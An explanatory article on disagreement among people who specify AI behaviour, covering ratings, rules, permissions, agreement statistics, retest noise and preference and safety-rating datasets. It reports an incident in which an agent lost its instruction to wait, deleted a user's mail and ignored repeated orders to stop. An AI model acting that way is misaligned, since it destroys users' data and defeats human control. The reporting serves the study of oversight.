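# How much people disagree when they set the rules for the same AI task

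## What does it mean for operators to disagree about the same task?

Anyone who puts an AI system to work has to tell it what to do and what to leave alone, and people differ over both even when the job is the same. Suppose three people give an AI assistant the same request, to tidy an inbox. A shop owner lets it delete anything more than a year old and send routine replies to customers. A solicitor, who has to keep records, forbids it to delete or send anything but lets it read and file every message. The third person is going through a divorce and cares little about what happens to old mail, as long as the assistant never opens a message from a lawyer or a bank. An assistant that did everything one of them allows would break a rule set by another.

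All three are operators. An operator is any person or organisation that sets the rules or goals an AI system works under, from someone with an email assistant to a company that trains a model for millions of users. A specification is everything an operator supplies to say how the system should behave. Operators disagree when they give different specifications for the same task.

Two people can agree entirely about what a task requires and still set different limits on how an assistant does it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping, and separated what the task authorised from what each person preferred. Paying for an airport ride that the user requested is part of the task, but the user may still want the assistant to ask before it pays. Reading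 the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget goes beyond the task, even if it looks useful.

### Five forms of specification

Operators specify what they want through ratings, demonstrations, reward functions, written rules or permissions. The form they use determines at what point their wishes affect the system.

Ratings come from annotators, people who judge AI outputs for pay or on request. An annotator might read two draft replies to an email and pick the better one, or give each a score or a written critique. Developers collect these judgements in bulk and train the system on them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach is appealing because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling it out.

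With demonstrations, a person does the task and the system learns to reproduce the result. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe something close to this in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, in a project on chronic illness at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They took care plans that clinicians had confirmed, steered an AI agent towards plans that differed from those as little as possible, and stored the procedure as a skill the agent could reuse.

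A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. A system then learns, or is programmed, to make that number as large as possible. For the inbox, a programmer might give one point for each message in the right folder and subtract a hundred for each deletion the user regrets.

Written rules range from a single typed sentence to a model spec or constitution, a document in which a developer states how its models should behave. They also include rubrics, which list the criteria for grading an answer and often give them weights. A model reads some rules as text while it works, and others shape its training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes both uses. The company trains its models towards the Model Spec and tests them against it. It also ranks instructions by authority, so that a model which receives conflicting instructions should follow the one with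 higher authority. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement where their instructions do not address the situation.

Permissions determine which actions an agent may take, typically by sorting them into allow, ask first and never. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems. Users of these systems state permissions in plain language, through fixed options, through structured rules or, in one system, as program code. Some systems check each action with an ordinary program, while others use a second AI model or ask the user every time. Commercial products mix these forms. For example, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents for which users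 set goals and "Custom Rules", with a separate check before the agent acts.

An accident in February 2026 shows how much the form of a rule can matter. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had spent weeks trying out an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox before connecting it to a real one, Fortune (2026) reported. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The real inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and the instruction was lost. The agent deleted mail and kept going despite repeated orders to stop. Yan takes the incident to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. If a setting outside the conversation had blocked the delete command, condensing the conversation could not have removed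 that block.

### How preferences become behaviour

Of the five, ratings go through the most steps before they affect the model. Each rating expresses a preference, a judgement that one output is better than another, though neither is forbidden. Developers use a large set of these preferences to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer by predicting how much people would like it. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a randomly chosen annotator preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

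Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer an assistant that deletes old newsletters unasked, and 40 prefer one that asks first. The formula converts this split into a score gap of about 0.4 points. It would give the same gap if all 100 shared the same weak preference and each chose deletion 60% of the time. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this way of fitting scores treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a single shared truth. The later training can then widen the gap. If the two behaviours start out equally likely and the drift penalty has a weight of 1, the trained assistant deletes unasked 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, even though 40 of the 100 annotators wanted it to ask.

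### Three kinds of disagreement

Sometimes people want different outcomes. The shop owner wants old mail gone and the solicitor wants it kept, so rewording either rule won't resolve their disagreement. In Michael and Roesner's example, a company could stop its agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. That rule would be too strict for a customer who wants a specialist travel service to have the details, and too loose for one who wants nobody to have them. OpenAI accepts that its own rules face this problem, since models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

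In other cases, people want the same outcome but write different rules for it. Suppose two colleagues both want never to lose a message that matters. One writes "never delete anything" and the other writes "delete newsletters and ask me about the rest", so their assistants behave differently from the start. Each colleague is guessing which rule will work, and experience influences such guesses. Xu and colleagues observed that clinicians in the same discipline can take different views of one patient because they have treated different patients before.

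Two people with the same aim may also end up with different rules because each leaves different things unsaid. Xu and colleagues separate explicit constraints, which are written in a law, policy or guideline, from implicit ones, which come from professional habit. For example, a teacher marking an exam may have firm expectations about what proves that a pupil has understood, even though the marking guide doesn't mention them. Casual instructions also leave things unsaid. According to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), users often reveal what an agent may do through the way they phrase a request, sometimes only by implication, and a model that predicts permissions from that phrasing can make mistakes when the request is unclear.

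People can also accept the same rule but read it differently. "Delete old newsletters" leaves open whether a shop's order confirmation with advertisements underneath counts as a newsletter, and whether "old" means a month or a year. Xu and colleagues built a system to predict which of 128 local councils were heading for financial distress. Their first model exposed inconsistencies in how auditors had interpreted the existing criteria across councils and years. On review, the auditors realised that their assessments had been combining two separate questions: whether a council was short of cash now, and whether its finances could last. They revised the criteria, and the next version of the model matched their judgement better. Some of the inconsistency may have had another cause, because assessment practice had also changed over the years. OpenAI also lists ambiguities that allow several reasonable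 interpretations among the usual reasons for revising its own document.

All of these cases look much the same to an outside observer, who sees only two specifications, or two ratings, that do not match. Sometimes the disagreement is hidden. The shop owner and the solicitor could both agree to the rule "delete only junk" and not discover that they disagree until the assistant reached a three-year-old invoice. It matters which cause is at work because each needs a different remedy. If people read a rule differently, clearer wording helps. If they share a goal but set different rules, they may converge once they see what their rules do to real messages. If they want different outcomes, someone has to choose between them, find a compromise or give each a separate system.

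### Constraints and preferences

The examples so far mix preferences with constraints. A constraint is a rule in the specification that forbids the system from doing something, or allows it only under a condition, such as asking first. OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar distinction. Its hard rules, mostly prohibitions, bind the model whatever a user or developer says. Its defaults are the model's best guess at what people want when they have not said, and they cover matters a user can change, such as tone and format.

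Constraints tend to concern rare cases. If a firm's inbox has 10,000 messages and three of them hold the only copies of signed contracts, a rule against deleting contracts affects only those three. A reviewer who checks 200 of the assistant's decisions at random will miss all three about 94 times in 100, so ratings of ordinary work are very weak evidence of whether the assistant respects the rule. Measures of agreement between people have the same problem. Two partners who differ only over those three messages give the same judgement on 99.97% of items, a share known as raw agreement.

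Good work elsewhere also can't always make up for a violation. The reward function described earlier gives one point for a message in the right folder and takes away a hundred for a deletion the user regrets. A fast assistant files 9,999 messages correctly and deletes one contract, for a score of 9,899. A careful one leaves 200 doubtful messages for a person to check, files the other 9,800 correctly and deletes nothing, for a score of 9,800. Training on this function favours the fast assistant, which is the one the firm would switch off. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the order here, but under any finite penalty, enough correctly filed messages can outweigh a deleted contract, and a partner who said "never" ruled that out. The usual way to express such a rule mathematically is to take it out of the sum, so that the system maximises its score only over the courses of action that break no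 constraint.

Many constraints are softer than this. Xu and colleagues call a constraint hard when the system must satisfy it, and soft when people may allow exceptions or balance it against other considerations. In their healthcare project, some requirements of clinical practice guidelines could be hard, while advice from optional handbooks was soft and could give way to a particular patient's needs. Operators can therefore agree that a limit exists and disagree about how firm it is. People disagree in this way even about access to sensitive data. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 61.7% of the software practitioners surveyed said they would never grant it to an agent, while the rest did not rule it out.

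### Where the evidence comes from

The obvious way to study this disagreement is to give many operators the same task and compare the specifications they write. Few studies do this. Yan's comes close, with 113 people supervising the same 18 actions, but only 35 of them wrote standing rules, four each, and the simulation involved no one's real email or money. Michael and Roesner compared the designs of permission systems and tried five commercial agents themselves, so their work shows what users can specify but not what they would choose.

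Much of what researchers know therefore comes from people who stand in for operators. Annotators are the most studied, and they usually judge outputs that someone else selected, for a product they may never use. Researchers have to infer the limits annotators would set from their preferences, which is hard for rare cases. Halpern and colleagues add that the comparisons cover a sparse set of prompts and answers and come from a small group of evaluators, so a reward model has to extend their views to a much wider population. Programmers who write objectives in experiments produce real specifications, but they have skills that most people with an email assistant lack. Survey participants say what they would allow, but no agent will act on their answers.

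Organisations that write rules for widely used AI systems would be the most informative to study, but they mostly keep their disagreements private. Dozens of people have contributed text to OpenAI's Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI reports that people could often reach consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. The published document contains the rules they settled on but doesn't record how much they disagreed at first.

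## How is disagreement measured, and how is it told apart from noise?

When two operators have judged the same cases, the simplest way to compare them is to count how often they match. Suppose each of them goes through a log of 100 actions that an agent wants to take, and marks every action as allowed or forbidden:

| | Second operator allows | Second operator forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator allows | 80 | 5 | 85 |
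| First operator forbids | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 85 actions, so their raw agreement is 85%. Two operators who both allowed most actions but had nothing else in common would agree almost as often. If both gave verdicts at random, at the rates in the table, they would both allow an action 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the time and both forbid it 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of the time, so they would agree 78% of the time by chance.

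Cohen's kappa measures how far two people get beyond chance, as a share of how far they could get:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The disagreement is clearest in the prohibitions. The two operators forbid 20 actions between them, but both forbid only 5 of these. An agent that followed the first operator's verdicts would take half of the actions the second forbids, and one that followed the second's would take two-thirds of the actions the first forbids. Because nobody objects to most of what an agent does, raw agreement on a log of ordinary work can be high even when operators disagree widely about constraints.

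Kappa only partly helps with this, because it depends on how common forbidden actions are. If the two operators disagreed on the same 15 actions but both allowed 40 and both forbade 45, raw agreement would still be 85%, while kappa would be 0.70. Kappa also becomes unstable when forbidden actions are very rare. In the earlier example of three contracts among 10,000 messages, kappa is 0 if one partner protects all three and the other protects none, but 0.50 if the other protects just one. For rare constraints, the plain count, such as 5 shared out of 20, is more informative than the percentage or kappa.

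### More people and finer answers

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups and requires the same number of judgements for every item, though different people may judge different items. It averages the share of rater pairs who agree on each item, and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group uses each answer.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some judgements are missing, and researchers can choose how much each mismatch counts, so that on a five-point scale 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses alpha because its annotators rated on a five-point scale and did not all see the same items. Alpha also works when each answer is a set. In *How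 Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), each annotator listed the techniques of social influence in a text, and lists that shared more techniques counted as closer.

A single figure for a group's disagreement may not show whether its members are scattered or split into camps. To distinguish the two, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an Opposition Index, which equals 2 × the smaller of the shares of low and high ratings × (1 − the share of middle ratings). Suppose eight people rate, from 0 to 4, how acceptable it is for an assistant to send a reply unasked. In one group, four people answer 1 and four answer 3. In another, six answer 2, one answers 0 and one answers 4. The variance is identical, but the index is 1 for the first group and about 0.06 for the second. If an operator has to choose a single setting, a middling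 one could satisfy most of the second group but perhaps nobody in the first.

### Comparing rules and verdicts

People who write rules may never judge the same items, so researchers compare their lists of rules directly. They usually measure overlap by dividing the number of rules on both lists by the number on at least one. For the forbidden actions above, this gives 5/20, or 25%.

Measuring disagreement between written rules requires deciding when two rules count as the same. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written grading criteria, matches two rules only if they would accept and reject the same responses in practice. "Never delete contracts" and "never delete legal documents" would not match. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used a looser standard in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*. They had 30 people work with an AI agent on writing abstracts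 or making charts, and collected each person's criteria for the result. A criterion counted as shared if more than 60% of the other people's lists for that task also covered it. By that standard, 67.9% of criteria were shared for abstracts and 70.7% for charts. However, an AI model drafted the first version of every list, so some of the overlap may come from the drafts.

List overlap also gives every rule the same weight, whether it concerns fonts or bank transfers. The alternative is to apply both specifications to the same cases and count how often the verdicts differ. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Counts as the Same Task?* with two rules for deciding whether an edited test case was still a fair test of an AI agent. One rule accepted any well-formed edit, while the other also required the facts that define the task to stay the same. The verdicts differed on 128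 of 1,792 cases, about 7%, and in all 128 the edit had changed the task, for instance by naming a different payee. Both rules came from one research team, so the result doesn't measure disagreement between operators, but the same method would apply.

The amount of disagreement measured depends heavily on which cases are tested. Two specifications that differ only over contracts will always give the same verdicts on an inbox that contains no contracts. Cases near the edge of each rule show whether two specifications differ at all, and a random sample of cases shows how often the difference would matter in ordinary use.

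### Asking the same person twice

People contradict themselves, so a single answer may not reflect a settled view. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the standard check, test–retest, in which researchers give the same person some of the same items again after a while and compare the answers.

Comparing how often operators disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves separates lasting differences from noise. Suppose one operator forbids an action with probability p, another forbids it with probability q, and each answer is independent of the others. The rate at which they disagree with each other then equals the average rate at which they disagree with themselves, plus (p − q)². If p is 90% and q is 40%, they disagree with each other 58% of the time. The first contradicts their own earlier answer 18% of the time and the second 48%, an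 average of 33%. The remaining 25 percentage points come from a lasting difference between the two.

Some of the best repeated measurements concern a choice with much higher stakes than email. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants did up to ten sessions in two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs were repeated, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to analyse. They gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on easy pairs, but only 86–88% of the time on controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

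On the most evenly divided pair, answers split 53% to 47%, so two people picked at random would disagree about half the time. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would contradict themselves about 24% of the time if asked twice. So roughly half or more of the disagreement on that pair reflects lasting differences between people.

A larger follow-up by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar instability. Its 404 participants each completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The instability also made people harder to predict. A model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and general decision pattern both shifted than for the steadiest group.

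For ordinary text labels, the balance can be quite different. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 people label 200 items across four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, and label them again two weeks later. The researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on. People matched their own first answers 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7%. By the formula above, people's inconsistency with themselves accounts for 25.8 of the 33.3 points of disagreement, which leaves 7.5 points for lasting differences between people. The split is rough with only 16 people, but a project that had each person label each item only once could not have estimated it.

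People can also change their minds about which AI answer is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. The researchers therefore excluded slight preferences when they tested their reward model.

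People's consistency varies with the task, so none of these percentages is a general rate of human inconsistency. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a specialist marking up the grammar of medieval Latin repeated earlier decisions at least 99% of the time, though the text was highly formulaic. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work weeks or months later. The two attempts agreed more on where segments began (kappa 0.47–0.73) than on the labels (0.17–0.29). If operators behave similarly, one could reliably notice that an action needs a decision but decide it differently a month later.

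The gap between sessions also matters, because people may remember their earlier answers if it is short. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported people's agreement with themselves. Most of those that gave enough detail had repeated the items within a single session. Two of the 56 compared different gaps, and in both, consistency fell as the gap grew.

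### When a changed answer is not noise

A person who answers differently the second time may have been careless or may have reconsidered. Boerstler and colleagues found little sign of carelessness. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. These participants may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. The distinction matters because an AI system should arguably follow changes that people have thought through, but not those caused by fatigue.

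Two people's scores can also change together. According to *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators who scored a set of texts a second time agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with their own first scores. They may have developed a shared understanding of the task. The choice of texts could also explain some of this agreement, because the set included texts on which their first scores had been very far apart, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle on a second try.

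Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to work out why people differ. They reasoned that if people repeat their own answers but disagree with one another, they probably hold different views, and if they also change their own answers, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. They tested this by having two experts classify items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The classifications were not significantly related to the agreement figures, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Retesting can therefore show how much of a disagreement lasts, but not yet what causes it.

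The method of analysis can also add noise. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, and models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80%. But when the researchers simulated participants who applied one fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89%. Without a baseline like this, anyone who infers an operator's specification from a limited number of choices will mistake estimation error for a change of mind.

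### Auditing the rater's state

When a developer pools many judgements, random inconsistency mostly cancels out, but a shift that pushes many raters in the same direction does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could cause such a shift, for example by making raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort.

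Suppose a fifth of judgements come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split would become 53% to 47% in favour of the comforting answer, and collecting more judgements would not correct it. A reward model trained on these judgements would score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher. With the drift penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example, training would raise the chance of giving the comforting answer from 50% to 77%. Checks on agreement between raters may miss the problem, because people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

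Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using records that developers may already have to test whether working conditions affect raters' preferences. An auditor would check whether a rater's preferences drift with time on task or shift after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters change at once when a vendor alters its policies, while accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the models being compared. If preferences didn't change once these factors were accounted for, the hypothesis would be weaker. Nobody has yet shown the effect in preference data for AI training, and the most direct test needs records on individual raters that companies keep private.

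*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) offers weak evidence that working patterns affect agreement. When all the annotators of a tweet labelled it within a minute of each other, kappa was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 33 points lower. But the wider gaps came mostly in later batches, when annotators were under academic pressure, and people who label the same tweet within a minute may be working side by side. A planned retest would be better evidence if it gave a rater the same items both when fresh and when tired, since someone exhausted both times could be perfectly consistent.

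### Which measure suits which specification

For ratings, alpha is usually the best starting point, along with the Opposition Index to reveal camps and a retest to estimate noise. For permissions, kappa or alpha is suitable if every operator has judged the same actions. Because "allow", "ask first" and "never" form an ordered scale, alpha can treat "allow" versus "never" as the largest disagreement. The number of shared prohibitions should be reported alongside either statistic.

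Measuring disagreement between written rules requires comparing both how much the lists overlap and what verdicts they lead to, because similarly worded rules can produce different behaviour, and vice versa. Demonstrations are best compared by their results, since two people may reach the same outcome by different steps. Shahriyar and colleagues found that replaying a saved solution failed on 32 of 96 altered test cases, even though another approved route still completed the task.

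Reward functions are the easiest to misread because their numbers have no common unit. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which outcome is best. The meaningful comparison is between the courses of action that each function ranks highest. The two inbox functions from earlier differ only in the penalty for a regretted deletion, yet they favour assistants that behave in opposite ways.

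## How often do people disagree when they judge the same AI outputs?

People who compare the same two AI answers often disagree about which is better. In research from 2020, when language models trained on human comparisons were still new, annotators disagreed up to 40% of the time (cited in *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023). Few later datasets allow a similar check, because many collected only one judgement per item or did not record who made it. The exceptions suggest that disagreement has remained common as models have improved.

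### Choosing the better answer

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the comparisons, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators of the same type would not differ from one another.

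When the two people in a pool disagree, there is no majority, so the results depend heavily on how the analyst resolves the disagreement. Across all the comparisons, experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite answers from 2.5% to 29.8% of the time, depending on the rule used. To avoid choosing a rule, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one side called a tie.

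Jha found much the same in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers that both its authors and recruited experts judged. On the 246 items where the authors all agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups' verdicts differed 30.5% of the time, and they picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

These reversals do not necessarily mean that experts want different things from crowdworkers, because two people can agree by chance. If every annotator, expert or not, had an 80% chance of preferring one answer and a 20% chance of preferring the other, two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite answers 11% of the time. Much of the 9.2% could therefore come from differences between individuals. However, Jha found that three AI judges, models that grade answers in place of people, agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. This is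 weak evidence of a real difference between the pools, since it could also arise if the crowdworkers were more consistent.

The two pools' majority verdicts differed about half the time, whether the models being compared were close in quality or far apart.

MultiPref had only two annotators in each pool, so it can't show how opinion is distributed on a single item. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to requests that had no single right answer. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs their judgements were spread almost evenly across all the options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

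### Why the rankings stayed the same

Although experts and crowdworkers disagreed so often, their judgements produced the same ranking of the six MultiPref models. The two sets of judgements in MT-Bench also produced identical rankings of six other models. A model's rank depends on its win rate, which in MultiPref is averaged over thousands of comparisons. If crowdworkers favour a model more than experts do in some comparisons and less in others, the differences largely cancel. Replacing experts with crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

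Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their score changes is larger than the gap between their scores. Jha estimated that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two MultiPref models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time, so the identical rankings were partly luck.

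A longer ranking would be less stable because its models would be closer together. Ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs would be about 86%, and with 20 models a swap would be almost certain. These estimates assume that the changes in win rate are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with only six models.

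### The answers people get to choose from

Measured disagreement also depends on which answers people see. If every answer reflects similar values, annotators with different values may have little to disagree about.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60 and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was a model's default answer. For example, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might appeal to faith, and another might offer secular comfort.

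Most of the requests covered two dimensions that researchers use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasising economic and physical security to emphasising self-expression. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but many leaned towards each combination of extremes.

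The researchers then had 21 AI models answer the same requests freely. Nearly all the models' average scores in English were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range.

The survey probably overstates how much people's values vary. If the requests were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension came from at most about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would typically score between 0.35 and 0.65, so chance alone would place many people on one side or the other. The models' scores would vary less by chance because they averaged more requests. But chance does not explain why the models clustered on one side while people centred on the middle.

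The models' similarity limits what ordinary preference data can reveal. Four answers drawn independently from a model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can study disagreement on identical items.

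PRISM, a dataset built to study differing preferences, can't be used to measure how often people disagree about the same outputs, because its participants generally scored different answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and scored answers from up to four of 21 models at a time. Suppose one person asks about abortion and gives a model 90 out of 100, while another asks about immigration and gives the same model 40. They may want different things from the model, or it may have answered one question better. Even two people who both asked whether God exists would generally have scored different answers.

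When the models in PRISM were ranked by participants' overall preferences, one ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than in the full sample, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Random samples of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings, so chance may explain some of these changes. No model satisfied a majority. The best choice for the American sample would be a participant's favourite 45% of the time when shown alongside three others, compared with 25% if people liked all the models equally.

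Age also affects which models people prefer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records voters' backgrounds and contains 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). Preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or political affiliation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, did better among older voters. People aged 55 and over also declared ties 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34.

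### Judging what is unsafe

Safety ratings are closer to constraints than comparisons are, because annotators judge whether an output is harmful rather than which of two they prefer. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected such ratings in *DICES Dataset* for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In DICES-350, one part of the dataset, 123 Americans judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor-quality work, leaving 104. Each annotator answered 16 questions about problems such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a yes to any of them counted as an "unsafe" rating.

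About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Prabhakaran and colleagues found that agreement between men and women, corrected for chance, was 0.175. Given those proportions, this means that a randomly chosen man and woman would disagree about roughly 43% of the conversations. The larger part of the dataset, DICES-990, contains 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

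Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, ran a similar study, called DIVE, of AI-generated images. They recruited annotators from 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. After quality checks, 637 people remained. Between 20 and 30 of them rated the harmfulness of each of 1,000 images, shown with its prompt, on a five-point scale. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.24.

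Agreement was somewhat higher in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's written answers to prompts related to gender. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each demographic group compared. The paper also reports that ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, but that figure makes disagreement look larger than it was because it counts a 4 against a 5 as a disagreement. Three people guessing at random on a five-point scale would differ 96% of the time.

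None of these figures measures how often people disagree about ordinary AI outputs. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that had already divided annotators trained in safety policy, and the DICES conversations were deliberately provocative. Ali and colleagues used a chatbot without safety filtering, which produced a wide range of answers. Some of those answers were probably easy to judge, which may be one reason their annotators agreed more.

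Some of the disagreement also came from people misunderstanding the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple set of rules to each DICES-350 annotator's verdicts. The rules suggested that some people had marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.

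### Differences between groups

Women tended to see more harm than men. In DIVE, a randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. Ali and colleagues found that men rated answers as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they do not convert directly into points on the five-point scale.

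The effects of other characteristics depended more on the question. In DIVE, Black annotators gave higher harm scores than White annotators, with a probability of 57%. Ali and colleagues found no significant effect of ethnicity on toxicity ratings, but Black participants rated the chatbot's answers as more sensitive and emotionally aware than White participants did. Conservatives also rated both qualities higher than liberals did. Age made almost no difference to how harmful people found the images in DIVE, but in the chatbot study, participants in their fifties found the answers less helpful than the youngest adults did.

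Many of these differences are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the differences between people in the same group. If harm scores follow a bell curve, a probability of 55% means a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between women and men. Gender would then account for less than 1% of the variation in scores. The larger gap between Black and White annotators would account for about 1.5%.

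In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for requests to AI systems, rather than their outputs. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People's demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27%. The rest includes inconsistency and differences between individuals that these measures didn't capture.

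Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the two kinds of difference directly in DICES-350. They calculated chance-corrected agreement among the members of each group, then between the group and everyone else:

| Group | Within the group | With everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Generation Z | 0.166 | 0.172 |
| Millennials | 0.189 | 0.179 |
| Generation X and older | 0.166 | 0.171 |
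| Latino annotators | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| White annotators | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |

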